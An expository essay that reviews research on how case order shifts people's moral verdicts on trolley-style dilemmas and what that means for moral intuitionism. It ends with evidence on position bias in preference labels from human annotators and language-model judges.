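Parducci (1968), in *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments*, found that people judge a misdeed more severely when it follows minor ones. By the same logic, it should seem milder after something worse. The misdeeds ranged from keeping a dime found in a telephone booth to poisoning a neighbor's dog because its barking is a nuisance.

In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) used sixteen of these acts but presented them in pairs and asked students how wrong it would be to do both. The judgments were closer to the worse act than an average of the two would be. So the same kind of material can produce contrast when people rate acts separately and a pull toward the worse act when they judge two together. The trolley results look more like the pull toward the worse act, although participants rated the cases one by one.

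Psychologists often explain the difference by how similar the two items seem. If people see the second item as the same sort of thing as the first, they look for what the two share, and their judgment of the second moves toward their judgment of the first. If they see it as a different sort of thing, they use the first as a standard of comparison, and their judgment moves away. The news site PsyPost describes an experiment in which people scored two gymnasts in a row. Researchers produced either effect by telling participants that the gymnasts had the same nationality or different ones.

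This plausibly explains the results for Push and Switch, which both ask whether to kill one person to save several, but it is much less helpful for predicting new results. The organ donation cases and the shipwreck cases are both closely matched pairs, yet judgments moved toward the earlier verdict in the first pair and away from it in the second. The difference could be explained after the fact by saying that drawing lots makes the shipwreck cases seem different in kind. Push and PosPush also look alike, but they produced no effect in either direction.

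Some contrast effects may only reflect how people use a rating scale. After a list of trivial offenses, a person may give a moderately bad act the most severe rating because nothing worse has appeared. This can't fully explain the result for the sailors, because guilty verdicts also increased.

In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado considered a more specific explanation, that the captain case may have shown participants a fairer way to choose the victim, which they would otherwise have overlooked. If so, pointing this out should have the same effect as the case itself. In one study, a prosecutor told participants that the sailors could have drawn lots, and 75% convicted, compared with 71% of those who heard no such argument. In another, the prosecutor described how the crew of the whaling ship *Essex* drew lots after their ship sank in 1820, and 68% convicted,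 compared with 63% without the story. Neither difference was significant, whereas judging the captain case first had raised convictions to 92%.

The *Essex* story did get the idea across to some people. Asked afterward what the sailors could have done differently, 37% of those who heard it mentioned a lottery or a joint decision, compared with 9% of the others. Most of those who heard the story still mentioned neither, so the test may have been too weak. Troop and Lagnado also had students discuss the apprentice case in groups of about six, to see whether someone would raise the idea of a lottery. The conviction rate was 72% with or without discussion. Judging a full case may affect people in a way that hearing the relevant point does not, but the studies don't show how.

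The sailor results are also a problem for causal model theory. Both cases are causal chains in which a death provides the food that keeps the others alive, and the theory allows judgments to move only toward the earlier case.

### Teacups instead of people

Mihailov and colleagues tested emotion against causal model theory by keeping the causal structure of the trolley cases and trying to remove as much of the emotion as possible. They first replaced the push with a trapdoor opened by remote control. Participants' ratings of the trapdoor case and Switch differed by 0.24 standard deviations when the trapdoor case came first and by 0.52 when Switch did. The difference between these gaps was significant, but order did not significantly change the ratings of either case by itself (p = 0.15 for Switch), so the experiment is only modest evidence that order effects survive without physical force.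 The trapdoor also still kills someone, and they did not measure how upsetting participants found it.

Next they replaced the human victims with teacups, using cases that Nichols and Mallon had devised. In the counterpart of Switch, a toy train is about to break five teacups, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will break one. In the counterpart of Push, a toy truck is about to hit the cups, and the only way to stop it in time is to throw one of the cups at it. These cases have the same fork and chain as the originals.

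Order made no detectable difference when 333 participants judged whether the person had violated a household rule against breaking teacups. They thought throwing a cup violated the rule more clearly than diverting the train, so they had noticed the distinction between the cases. Order did matter when a separate group of 311 people judged whether the person *should* break the cup. They found diverting the train less acceptable after the throwing case, by 0.45 standard deviations, and throwing the cup more acceptable after the train case, by 0.27 standard deviations.

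The type of question can't fully explain why the effect disappeared in one experiment but not the other. In a final experiment, again with human victims, Mihailov and colleagues asked some participants whether the person in each case had violated the rule not to kill. Order affected Switch and Push differently, as usual, though the change for Switch alone was not quite significant (p = 0.053). People can therefore show an order effect when judging whether someone broke a rule, at least when the rule protects people.

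The teacup results show that case order effects don't always depend on strong emotion, since few people are likely to have been very distressed about broken teacups. Mihailov and colleagues conclude that their experiments support causal model theory overall, but the theory explains the second teacup experiment no better than emotion does. In that experiment, breaking the thrown cup saves the other five, so approval of the train case should have had no separate causal path to map onto. Mihailov and colleagues suggest that causal paths matter less when the things being sacrificed have no rights. That might explain why order had no effect on judgments about the household rule, but not why approval carried over when the question was what the person should do.

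Schwitzgebel and Cushman's combination of consistency and emotion explains this result rather better. If a desire for consistency works in both directions, and emotion normally keeps the verdict on Push from changing, removing the emotion should make the effect symmetrical. Mihailov and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and they call the symmetrical effect a puzzle. They mention anchoring, in which people start from their first rating and adjust too little, but say it isn't clear what would produce the transfer.

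The combined explanation can't account for Push and PosPush, where causal model theory is strongest, or for the household rule, where order made no difference even though people had no strong feelings that would keep them to either verdict. Neither explanation shows why judgments of the apprentice case moved away from the earlier verdict. The symmetrical effect comes from a single experiment, and Mihailov and colleagues say it needs replication.

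## Whether case order shows moral judgment to be unreliable

Knowing what causes the order effect would not settle whether people are making a mistake. Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, argued that framing effects, among which he included order effects, give us reason to distrust our moral intuitions, the moral beliefs we hold without inferring them from other beliefs. Applied to case order, the argument is roughly this:

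1. The order in which someone considers two cases is irrelevant to whether the action in either case is right.
2. People's judgments of some cases vary with that order.
3. Judgments that vary with an irrelevant factor are unreliable, so nobody is justified in holding them without independent confirmation.
4. Therefore nobody is justified in holding these judgments without independent confirmation.

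Suppose Anna, who read Switch first, approves of diverting the trolley, while Ben, who read Push first, disapproves. If each would have reached the other's verdict had they read the cases in the other order, one of them is wrong, and they can't tell which from how obvious their verdicts seem. They need some further reason, such as an argument from a principle they have grounds to accept.

The conclusion is weaker than a claim that the verdicts are false, but it would still matter a great deal to moral philosophers, who often test theories against verdicts on cases like these. Sinnott-Armstrong also meant it to refute moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. To do that, the argument must cover moral intuitions in general, not only verdicts on trolley cases.

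### Learning from the earlier case

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, object that the argument treats two kinds of effect as one. In an "updating effect", people judge each case as they reach it, so one group has considered more than the other when it judges a given case. In a "genuine ordering effect", both groups have seen everything before they answer, and their answers still differ. Most trolley experiments measure updating effects.

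Ben may have learned something from Push before he rates Switch. Perhaps he believed that one should always do whatever saves the most lives, then realized from Push that this principle requires something he finds unacceptable. He would then have good reason to be less sure of the principle and of any verdict that depended on it. Horne and Livengood describe a study that used the organ transplant case to change people's agreement with a general moral belief. The experimenters mixed the case and the belief in with many others so that participants were less likely to remember their first rating and deliberately adjust it.

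Horne and Livengood argue that an updating effect alone gives no reason to think a judgment is unreliable, though they do not claim that judgments showing the effect are reliable. If the argument instead relies on genuine ordering effects, they think the evidence for its second premise is weak. They add that its third premise would then also imply that perception, memory, testimony and careful deliberation are unreliable, since all of them are sensitive to order.

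Order can make a difference even under a formal rule for revising beliefs. Jeffrey conditionalization, which Horne and Livengood discuss, applies when an experience changes someone's confidence in a claim *e* without making them certain of it. Their new confidence in a related claim *p* is

Cr_new(*p*) = Cr_old(*p* | *e*) × Cr_new(*e*) + Cr_old(*p* | not-*e*) × Cr_new(not-*e*).

Suppose *p* is 90% likely if *e* is true and 10% likely if *e* is false. One glimpse in poor light leaves someone 80% confident of *e*, and another leaves them 60% confident. Their final confidence in *p* is 58% if the 60% glimpse comes last and 74% if the 80% glimpse comes last, because the second glimpse replaces their earlier confidence in *e*. It is debatable whether the two sequences contain the same evidence, since a glimpse that leaves someone 60% confident after one experience might leave them more or less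 confident after another.

Such examples don't help much with trolley cases. A smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile, because the order is part of what happened. But the experimenter chooses the order of two imaginary trolley cases, so that order gives no information about either case.

The possibility that Ben learned from Push is harder to dismiss, and it fits the finding that verdicts on Switch change more than verdicts on Push. Someone who notices a conflict between two beliefs should usually give up the less secure one. But Anna reads Push too, a minute later. If it contains a good reason to disapprove of diverting the trolley, she should want to withdraw her approval, and experiments like the one in Göttingen did not let participants change their earlier answers. A fair test would let both groups revise both answers at the end. If Anna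 and Ben then agreed, learning could explain the original difference. It could not explain a disagreement that remained, because both would have considered the same cases.

### How many verdicts depend on order

An order effect can be real and still leave most people's verdicts unchanged. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) accepts that a belief is unjustified if it is too likely to be wrong, but points out that Sinnott-Armstrong never estimated how likely framing makes errors. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error would be too high.

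Demaree-Cotton compares two groups to estimate the chance that case order changes a participant's answer. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996), participants read about Nick, who wants to sell Kathy a car that he knows has a one-in-three chance of breaking down soon, and lies to her about it. They rated how immoral this was if the two were strangers, then acquaintances, then friends, or in the reverse order. Among those who started with strangers, 88% rated the lie worse between friends than between strangers, compared with 66% of those who started with friends. From this 22-point difference, Demaree-Cotton infers that a randomly chosen participant had a 22% chance of giving a different answer in the other order, and a 78% chance of giving the same one.

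Demaree-Cotton did this for a range of published effects on moral judgment, most of them order effects. On average, about 80% of participants would have given the same answer either way. The figure fell below 70% for only four of the thirty significant effects, and three of those came from the small Göttingen experiment. She concludes that the evidence doesn't show that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify belief.

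A weakness of her method is that the difference between two groups gives only a minimum for the share of people whose verdict depends on order. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in the net position bias. If a share *a* agree in one order and *b* in the other, the share whose answer depends on order is at least |*a* − *b*| and at most the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*. The table shows these limits for some of the results above.

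| Judgment | Agreement in each order | Smallest share affected | Largest share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend is worse (Haidt and Baron) | 88%, 66% | 22% | 46% |
| Pulling the lever in Switch is acceptable (Lanteri and colleagues) | 94%, 78% | 16% | 28% |
| Pushing the stranger is acceptable (Lanteri and colleagues) | 48%, 46% | 2% | 94% |
| Karl should not act in Switch (Göttingen) | 32%, 68% | 36% | 100% |

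The highest figures are very unlikely, since nearly everyone who approved of pushing in one order would have to disapprove in the other. But 80% is still only an upper limit on the average share of stable verdicts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, make a similar criticism of studies that compare separate groups. They tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people different framings, and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Within-subject studies still need to allow for random inconsistency.

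Another complication favors Demaree-Cotton. A person whose yes-or-no verdict depends on order is wrong in only one of the two orders. If both orders are equally common and 20% of people are like this, order produces errors in only 10% of judgments. For order alone to produce Sinnott-Armstrong's 45% error rate, it would have to determine the verdicts of 90% of people. But people can also give the same wrong answer in both orders, so Demaree-Cotton is misleading in calling a judgment "80% reliable" because 80% of people would give the same verdict in both orders.

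The averages also don't show whether order affects everyone's verdicts some of the time or a minority's verdicts all of the time. Demaree-Cotton considers both possibilities and suspects the truth is somewhere in between. A philosopher might tolerate a one-in-five chance that order determined a particular verdict, but worry more about a one-in-five chance of being someone whose verdicts on such cases always depend on order.

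In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow replied to Demaree-Cotton that framing can change how strongly people hold an intuition without changing their verdict. This matters if philosophers treat stronger intuitions as better evidence, or use strength to decide which of two conflicting intuitions to give up.

### Steadier condemnations

Since order changes verdicts on Push less than verdicts on Switch, perhaps the argument counts only against approvals. The best data on this come from an experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), whose 1,418 participants all had graduate degrees. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, a case in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the trolley's path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

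| Case | Average badness when judged first | Average badness when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Ratings of Switch moved a full point, from the good side of the scale to just past its midpoint. Ratings of Push and Drop moved less, but both changes were significant and toward leniency. Order therefore affected condemnations too, though less than approvals. The small experiments that found no change in Push may have missed an effect of this size.

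A strong feeling could keep a mistaken verdict in place, so the stability of a condemnation is not evidence that it is true. Philosophers also often need both verdicts. The doctrine of double effect, for example, draws support from the judgment that diverting the trolley (Switch) is permissible and pushing the man (Push) is not. If the verdict on Switch is unstable, the contrast between the two cases is unstable too. In the 2015 experiment, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first.

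### Philosophers' own verdicts

A common reply is that these problems affect amateurs, and that professional philosophers judge cases more reliably. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, point out that this defense requires philosophers' intuitions to be better than other people's as well as different. They asked participants whether someone has a moral obligation to shoot one captive to save several others. Among non-philosophers, 53% said yes when the person was called Jim and 19% when it was "you". Among philosophers, 9% said yes for Jim and 36% for "you", so their judgments were hardly more stable and shifted in the opposite direction.

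In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman had earlier tested the defense by varying the order of cases. The table shows how many people in each group rated Switch and Push as equally good or bad.

| Group | Equal ratings when Switch came first | Equal ratings when Push came first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
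| Philosophers with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The increase was at least as large for philosophers as for the other groups, though chance could explain the differences between the increases. Results were similar for pairs that contrast an action with an omission, such as snatching a life vest from a drowning person and failing to offer one. For these pairs, order changed the share of equal ratings by 13 points among philosophers, 11 among non-academics and 19 among other academics.

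These results also weaken the updating objection. Most philosophers already know both trolley cases, so reading Push again is unlikely to teach them anything about Switch. One might expect them to report the view they have defended in class for years rather than form a new judgment.

The 2015 experiment tested whether the effect would disappear among people who had such a view, or who thought harder. The 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy included 104 professors who specialized in ethics. Half of all participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to variants of the case. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others. Reflection affected their judgments, since 39% rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But it did not detectably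 reduce the influence of order.

Expertise did not reduce the order effect either, by any of the measures Schwitzgebel and Cushman used. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect (77%), already had a stable opinion (40%) or had expertise (20%) than among other philosophers. Equal ratings rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second among ethics specialists, and from 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers. The difference between those increases was not quite significant (p = 0.06), so it is weak evidence that specialists are more susceptible to order, but it gives no support to the idea that they are immune.

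The experiment is a limited test of philosophical practice. Fifteen seconds, or even a minute and a half, is not much time for reflection by a philosopher's standards. Philosophers normally compare cases side by side, revise their first reactions and face objections from colleagues. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that their opinions were unstable. The results are also compatible with many philosophers being unaffected. Schwitzgebel and Cushman wouldn't expect order to change the verdicts of someone like Thomson, but they have found no level of expertise at which the effect shrinks.

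### The doctrine of double effect

The updating objection can't explain one result of the 2012 study. After judging all the cases, participants said whether killing as a means is morally better than, worse than or the same as killing as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first answered "worse", in line with the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. Both groups had read the same cases by then, so this is a genuine ordering effect in Horne and Livengood's sense. Schwitzgebel suggests that some philosophers had let order influence their verdicts and then chosen a principle to fit those verdicts. If so, appealing to the principle would not provide the independent confirmation that the argument requires.

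The difference was much larger when the order of a second pair of cases pushed answers in the same direction. This pair tested moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more blameworthy than one who hits a tree. 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when both pairs came in the orders that encourage people to rate cases differently, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite orders. Demaree-Cotton had acknowledged that several influences might add up outside the laboratory. For example, if four independent factors each determined 20% of verdicts, together they would determine 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). Schwitzgebel's result suggests that order effects can accumulate, at least within a single questionnaire.

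But the basic effect did not recur in 2015, when 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% did after seeing Push or Drop first. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 points higher with Switch second to 6 points higher with Switch first, which excludes a 16-point effect like the one in 2012. Non-philosophers also endorsed the doctrine more often when Switch came second (58% against 51%). This was the reverse of the prediction, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman had no explanation for it.

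The later experiment differed from the earlier one in that half the participants had to reflect, half saw Drop instead of Push, and everyone judged two scenarios about risky rescue programs before the question about the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers who did not already know this line of research took part in conditions close to the original, too few to confirm or rule out the earlier effect. The later experiment also left out the moral luck cases, so the 42-point difference has not been retested. So far, there is good evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts on cases, but only weak evidence that it changes the principles they endorse.

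### Other framing effects among experts

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann looked for expertise more broadly. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each framed in a way expected to raise or lower agreement. In one, a man on a pier can make noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants read either that the noise would save the swimmers or that it would kill the fisherman, and rated how much they agreed that the man should make it.

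Framing affected both philosophers and laypeople overall. The effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not significant. Philosophers showed a significant effect in only one of the five scenarios, a version of the familiar choice between a certain and a risky rescue program. Laypeople showed that effect and also responded to the wording of the shark case. Horvath and Wiegmann see the shark result as a real advantage for philosophers, though the effect in laypeople would not be significant after correcting for testing five scenarios. Changing who was acting, as in the test with Jim and "you", had no significant effect in either group. Horvath and Wiegmann think this bias probably doesn't exist, which is a reason for caution about the earlier results.

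All participants saw the scenarios in the same order, so the study does not test case order, but it does count against a general claim that philosophers are immune to irrelevant influences. Horvath and Wiegmann allow that philosophers may be better at resisting particular influences in particular circumstances, but only experiments could show which ones.

### Reasons instead of verdicts

An intuitionist could also give up on verdicts about whole cases and rely on simpler judgments. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we know directly that certain facts count for or against an action, such as the fact that it would keep a promise or harm someone. He denied that we can ever know what we ought to do after weighing all these considerations together. Philip Stratton-Lake has argued that an intuitionist like Ross therefore has little to fear from order effects. It is hard to imagine someone denying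 that killing an innocent person counts against an action, whatever case they considered beforehand.

Andow designed his experiments on reasons to test this prediction, and considered the order effects he found too small and inconsistent to discredit such judgments. His other results pose more of a problem for intuitionists. In one experiment, 204 people judged both Switch and Push. About 20% agreed that saving five lives counted in favor of acting in one case but not in the other, and 17% were similarly inconsistent about the bystander's death, although these facts are the same in both cases. Some may have misunderstood the question, but inconsistency persisted in a later experiment with clearer wording.

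Even if judgments about reasons were perfectly stable, they would not settle whether Anna or Ben should divert the trolley. Defending only judgments about reasons protects Ross's form of intuitionism, but it means conceding that verdicts on hard cases need further support.

### Using the verdicts as evidence

The argument is much less persuasive as a challenge to moral intuitions in general, because experimenters usually choose dilemmas on which people are torn. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing had less or no influence on questions where people had strong attitudes or a personal stake. Nobody has shown that reading a trolley case first would make people doubt that torturing a child for fun is wrong, and there is little reason to expect it.

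The difficulty is knowing which intuitions are secure. Philosophers who reported stable opinions were no less susceptible to order, so confidence in one's own stability is a poor guide. An experiment could identify the stable verdicts, but Sinnott-Armstrong can then say that their justification depends on the experiment. *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?* presents his position as a dilemma of this sort, in which our moral beliefs are unjustified if we have no reason to think they are reliably formed, and their justification is no longer independent of other beliefs if we do have such a reason.

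Demaree-Cotton replies that removing a reason for doubt is different from supplying the justification. Suppose someone sees a white wall, hears that the lighting might be deceptive, and then finds that the lighting is normal. Checking the light removed a doubt, but they still believe the wall is white because they can see it. This is a plausible defense of intuitionism, but it makes little difference to a philosopher who wants to use a verdict on Switch as evidence, because that verdict is already in doubt and someone still has to check it.

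In trolley cases, people's judgments about whether diverting the trolley is good or bad on balance, and whether it differs morally from pushing someone, depend partly on order. A theory that relies on either judgment needs to support it with another argument. The ranking of the cases is more stable. In 2015, only 2% of participants rated Switch worse than the case paired with it, and on average Push and Drop were rated worse than Switch in both orders. Physical contact can't fully explain this ranking, since Drop involves none. But some other bias could produce the same ranking in both orders, so its stability removes one reason to doubt it without showing that it is morally correct.

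## Response position in preference labels from people and models

Someone labeling preference data sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe a typical version of this task in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators working for Scale AI first scored each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then chose one of six statements, ranging from Response 1 being much better to Response 2 being much better, and explained their choice in writing. They could reject both responses as invalid, but they couldn't call them equally good, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look closely for small differences.

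A preference label can depend on which response in the pair comes first and on which pairs the annotator has already judged in the session. There is a good deal of evidence about position within a pair, most of it from language models, and much less about the influence of one label on the next.

### People choosing between two responses

Three to five annotators judged each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three judgments that agreed best. The average favored Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. They left the other 22%, where the average was roughly zero, out of the training data. Response 2 was therefore preferred in about 53% of the remaining 7,118 pairs, a split too uneven to be chance.

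Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Annotators may have favored the response they read last, which would be a recency effect, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so that Response 2 really was better more often.

Swapping the responses would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose Response 2 wins 53 of 100 pairs. If annotators ignore position and recognize the better response, the second position should win only 47 pairs after the swap. If the responses are equally good on average and annotators lean toward the second position, it should win 53 again. But the dataset records each pair in only one order, so this test would need new labels. If stronger models wrote more of the first responses, the true position effect could be larger than 5.1 points.

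Two other results don't settle whether position or quality explains the preference for Response 2. Response 2 also received the higher helpfulness score more often (39.3% of pairs against 33.9%). This might suggest that it was better, but annotators gave these scores as part of the same task, so position could have influenced both the scores and the choice. Most of the gap in choices comes from slight preferences, which favored Response 2 in 18.5% of pairs and Response 1 in 14.8%. We would expect this pattern if position decided close calls, but also if second responses were usually only a little better.

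Randomizing the order from the start would avoid the problem, because each model's responses would appear equally often in each position. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study in which workers rated how well language models did job tasks, includes ratings collected with and without randomization. In the randomized ratings, an average difference between positions can't come from differences between the models. The study fits a regression to both sets to estimate the effect of position and adjust the ratings collected without randomization.

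A newer dataset leaves open whether response position affects people's preferences. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares human and model judgments of 27,734 pairs of responses, in which people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. The paper presents this even split as a consequence of randomizing the positions. If the researchers shuffled the responses after people had voted, in order to test the models, the human figure would be close to 50% however strongly position had influenced the votes. If they shuffled them beforehand, the result would rule out a net preference for either position, but position could still have changed individual votes in both directions, with the changes canceling out.

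Votes from real use could provide better evidence. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two suggested pieces of code, one above the other, in random order. The tool collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users, who took a median of seven seconds to choose. It also logged which model's suggestion was on top, so anyone with the logs can calculate how often the top suggestion won. If it won more often, the result would be hard to interpret, because users pressed only tab to accept the top suggestion but shift and tab together to accept the bottom one.

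The clearest human result comes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange rather than from preference labeling. The site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest until August 2009, when it switched to random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment and found that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it was listed first than when the order was random. This effect grew with the number of answers on the page, perhaps because readers stopped before the end. A paid annotator with only two responses to read has less reason to stop early, so the effect could plausibly be smaller or reversed.

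### Language models as raters

Response position effects are easier to measure in language models than in people, because researchers can submit every pair in both orders. When Lee and colleagues did this with PaLM 2 in 2023, reversing the order changed which response the largest model preferred in 18% of pairs, compared with 56% for the smallest. They suggested that larger models are better at judging content and so depend less on position. They tested only pairs of summaries where human annotators strongly preferred one, so the rates might have been higher on an ordinary mix of pairs.

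Later results don't show such a simple relationship with size. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge pairs of responses with known human preferences. The models agreed with the human choice 63.0% of the time when that choice came first and 69.3% when it came second. The paper concludes that models tend to favor the second position.

These agreement rates give each model's net position bias. If a model agrees with people in a share *a* of pairs when their choice comes first, and in a share *b* when it comes second, its net bias toward the second response is *b* − *a*. The table shows this difference in percentage points for each model and task. A negative number means the model leans toward the first response. Llama has no figures for harmlessness because it refused too many of the comparisons.

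| Model | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | +26.5 | +6.1 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | −9.2 | −13.1 | +5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +66.3 | +12.8 | n/a |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.7 | +14.7 | n/a |
| Mistral 8x7B | +20.5 | +1.0 | −10.8 |
| Mistral 7B | −6.1 | −2.2 | −20.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24.5 | +0.2 | −10.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +22.3 | +15.0 | −12.0 |
| Average | +19.3 | +4.3 | −8.5 |

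The overall lean toward the second position comes mostly from summaries, and one result, Llama 3.1 70B on summaries, accounts for nearly half of it. When judging which response was less harmful, five of the six models leaned toward the first. He et al. suggest that models favor the second response because it is closer to the instructions at the end of the prompt, but that doesn't explain why most of the same models lean the other way on harmlessness.

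The effect of model size also depends on the task. On summaries, the larger model had the stronger position bias in all four model families, though the difference for Gemma is small enough to be chance. Lee and colleagues found the opposite on the same kind of task. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the smaller model had the stronger bias in every family with results. So a developer can't predict a model's position bias from its size, or assume that a bias measured on one task applies to another.

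For Llama 3.1 70B on summaries, the agreement rates also put the flip rate between 66% and 79%. The model agreed with people in only 27.5% of pairs when the human choice came first, but in 93.8% when it came second. The flip rate is at least the difference between these figures, and it is highest if the model chose the first summary both times in all 6.2% of pairs where it rejected the human choice in second place. Position therefore determined most of this model's labels, even though its agreement with people averaged 61% over both orders.

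Some models trained specifically to compare responses have the same problem. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reordering the responses within one benchmark's pairs changed the accuracy of the model RRM-7B from 75.8% to 29.6%. Testing only in the favorable order would have made it look like a fairly good judge.

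More capable models can also have a strong position bias. *Automated Concept Discovery* tested three models on its randomized pairs, and all three favored the second response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time, a net bias of over 20 points.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems much less affected by position in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. It ranked five responses to each of 3,000 questions five times, with the responses in a new random order each time. If position had no effect, each position should hold the top-ranked response 20% of the time. The shares ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, a spread of 4.5 points, which is small but more than chance would produce over 15,000 rankings.

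The 4.5-point spread isn't directly comparable with PaLM 2 L's 18%, because the spread is a net difference and the 18% is a flip rate. The agreement between GPT-5.2's repeated rankings better indicates how often its top choice changed. Its agreement about the best response was 0.71 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With five responses to choose from, this means that two rankings of the same question had different winners about 23% of the time. GPT-5.2 ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers, so the changes in order probably caused much of this disagreement.

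That 23% isn't directly comparable with PaLM 2 L's 18% either, because choosing the best of five similar responses is harder than choosing between two summaries, one of which people strongly prefer. But the 23% is far larger than the 4.5-point spread.

Yagubyan found a similar contrast with GPT-4.1-mini. The first response won most trials on 17 of 29 questions, a split that chance could easily explain. But when tested individually, 24 of the 29 questions showed a significant position effect.

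*When the Judge Acts* (2026) reports both measures for a Qwen model choosing the best of several images. The model picked the first image in 44.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% if its choices had been spread evenly, and its choice changed with the order for 54.0% of prompts. It still picked the first image 51.8% of the time after the researchers replaced the letters labeling the images with arbitrary codes, so it favored the position rather than the letter A.

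Wang and colleagues describe the 5.1-point gap in their human data as small, citing position biases of 25% to 75% in GPT-4 and Claude. That suggests the annotators favored one position less than those early models did. It doesn't show that order changed fewer of the annotators' verdicts, because nobody asked them to judge the same pairs again with the order reversed.

In one test from *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, position hid much of a model's preference for its own writing. Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions it had written and ones written by people. Among the items where it made the same choice in both orders, it preferred its own text 83% of the time. But position decided 72% of the items, and across all trials Llama chose its own text only 63% of the time. When the model-written descriptions came from other models, position decided only 26% of the items, so comparing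 raw win rates would underestimate how much Llama preferred its own writing.

### Closely matched responses

Position matters most when neither response is clearly better. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on correcting rankings made by model judges, uses a simple model that shows why. Let *x* be how much better one response is than the other, γ how sensitive the judge is to quality, and β how strongly the judge is drawn to the first position. The probability that the judge prefers this response is

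σ(γ*x* + β) when it comes first, and σ(γ*x* − β) when it comes second,

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If β = 0.4 and the two responses are equally good (*x* = 0), each wins 60% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, a difference of 20 points. With the same β, a much better response (γ*x* = 3) wins about 97% of the time in first position and 93% in second, a difference of only 4 points. The position effect is equally strong in both cases, but it changes fewer verdicts when the difference in quality is large. A judge with no randomness, which always picks the response with the higher total, would change its verdict with the order only in pairs where γ*x* is smaller in magnitude than β.

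In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 compared answers from three pairs of models. Its position bias was more noticeable when the two models performed similarly and almost disappeared when one was much better. The bias was also more noticeable on open-ended questions, such as writing tasks. Many moral questions are also open-ended, but this test did not examine them separately.

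Preference datasets probably contain many pairs of responses that are close in quality, because developers often generate both with the same model. If the task doesn't allow ties, annotators have to choose a winner anyway. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still received an overall preference for one response. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that comparisons capture differences too small to show on a five-point scale. They may be right, but these are also the pairs in which position could most easily affect the choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which added programming and multilingual tasks, kept the same answer options, none of which is a tie.

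An error in a single close pair probably matters little, because the losing response is nearly as good as the winner. The next section covers the effect of many such errors on a reward model.

### From one label to the next

An annotator's earlier judgments might affect later ones, as Push affected verdicts on Switch. Comparing two responses gives some protection against this. If an annotator becomes stricter during a session, they should judge both responses in the next pair more harshly by about the same amount, and still choose the better one. An earlier pair changes the choice only if it affects the annotator's view of one response more than the other. After several prompts about self-harm, for example, an annotator might start to favor whichever response is more cautious or more comforting. They might also fall into a habit of choosing the same side. Separate scores for each response,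 like the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, don't have this protection.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest a related effect, in which stressful working conditions or repeated exposure to distressing material may gradually change what annotators reward. They mainly predict that the longer annotators are exposed to such material, the more they prefer responses that validate the user's feelings unconditionally.

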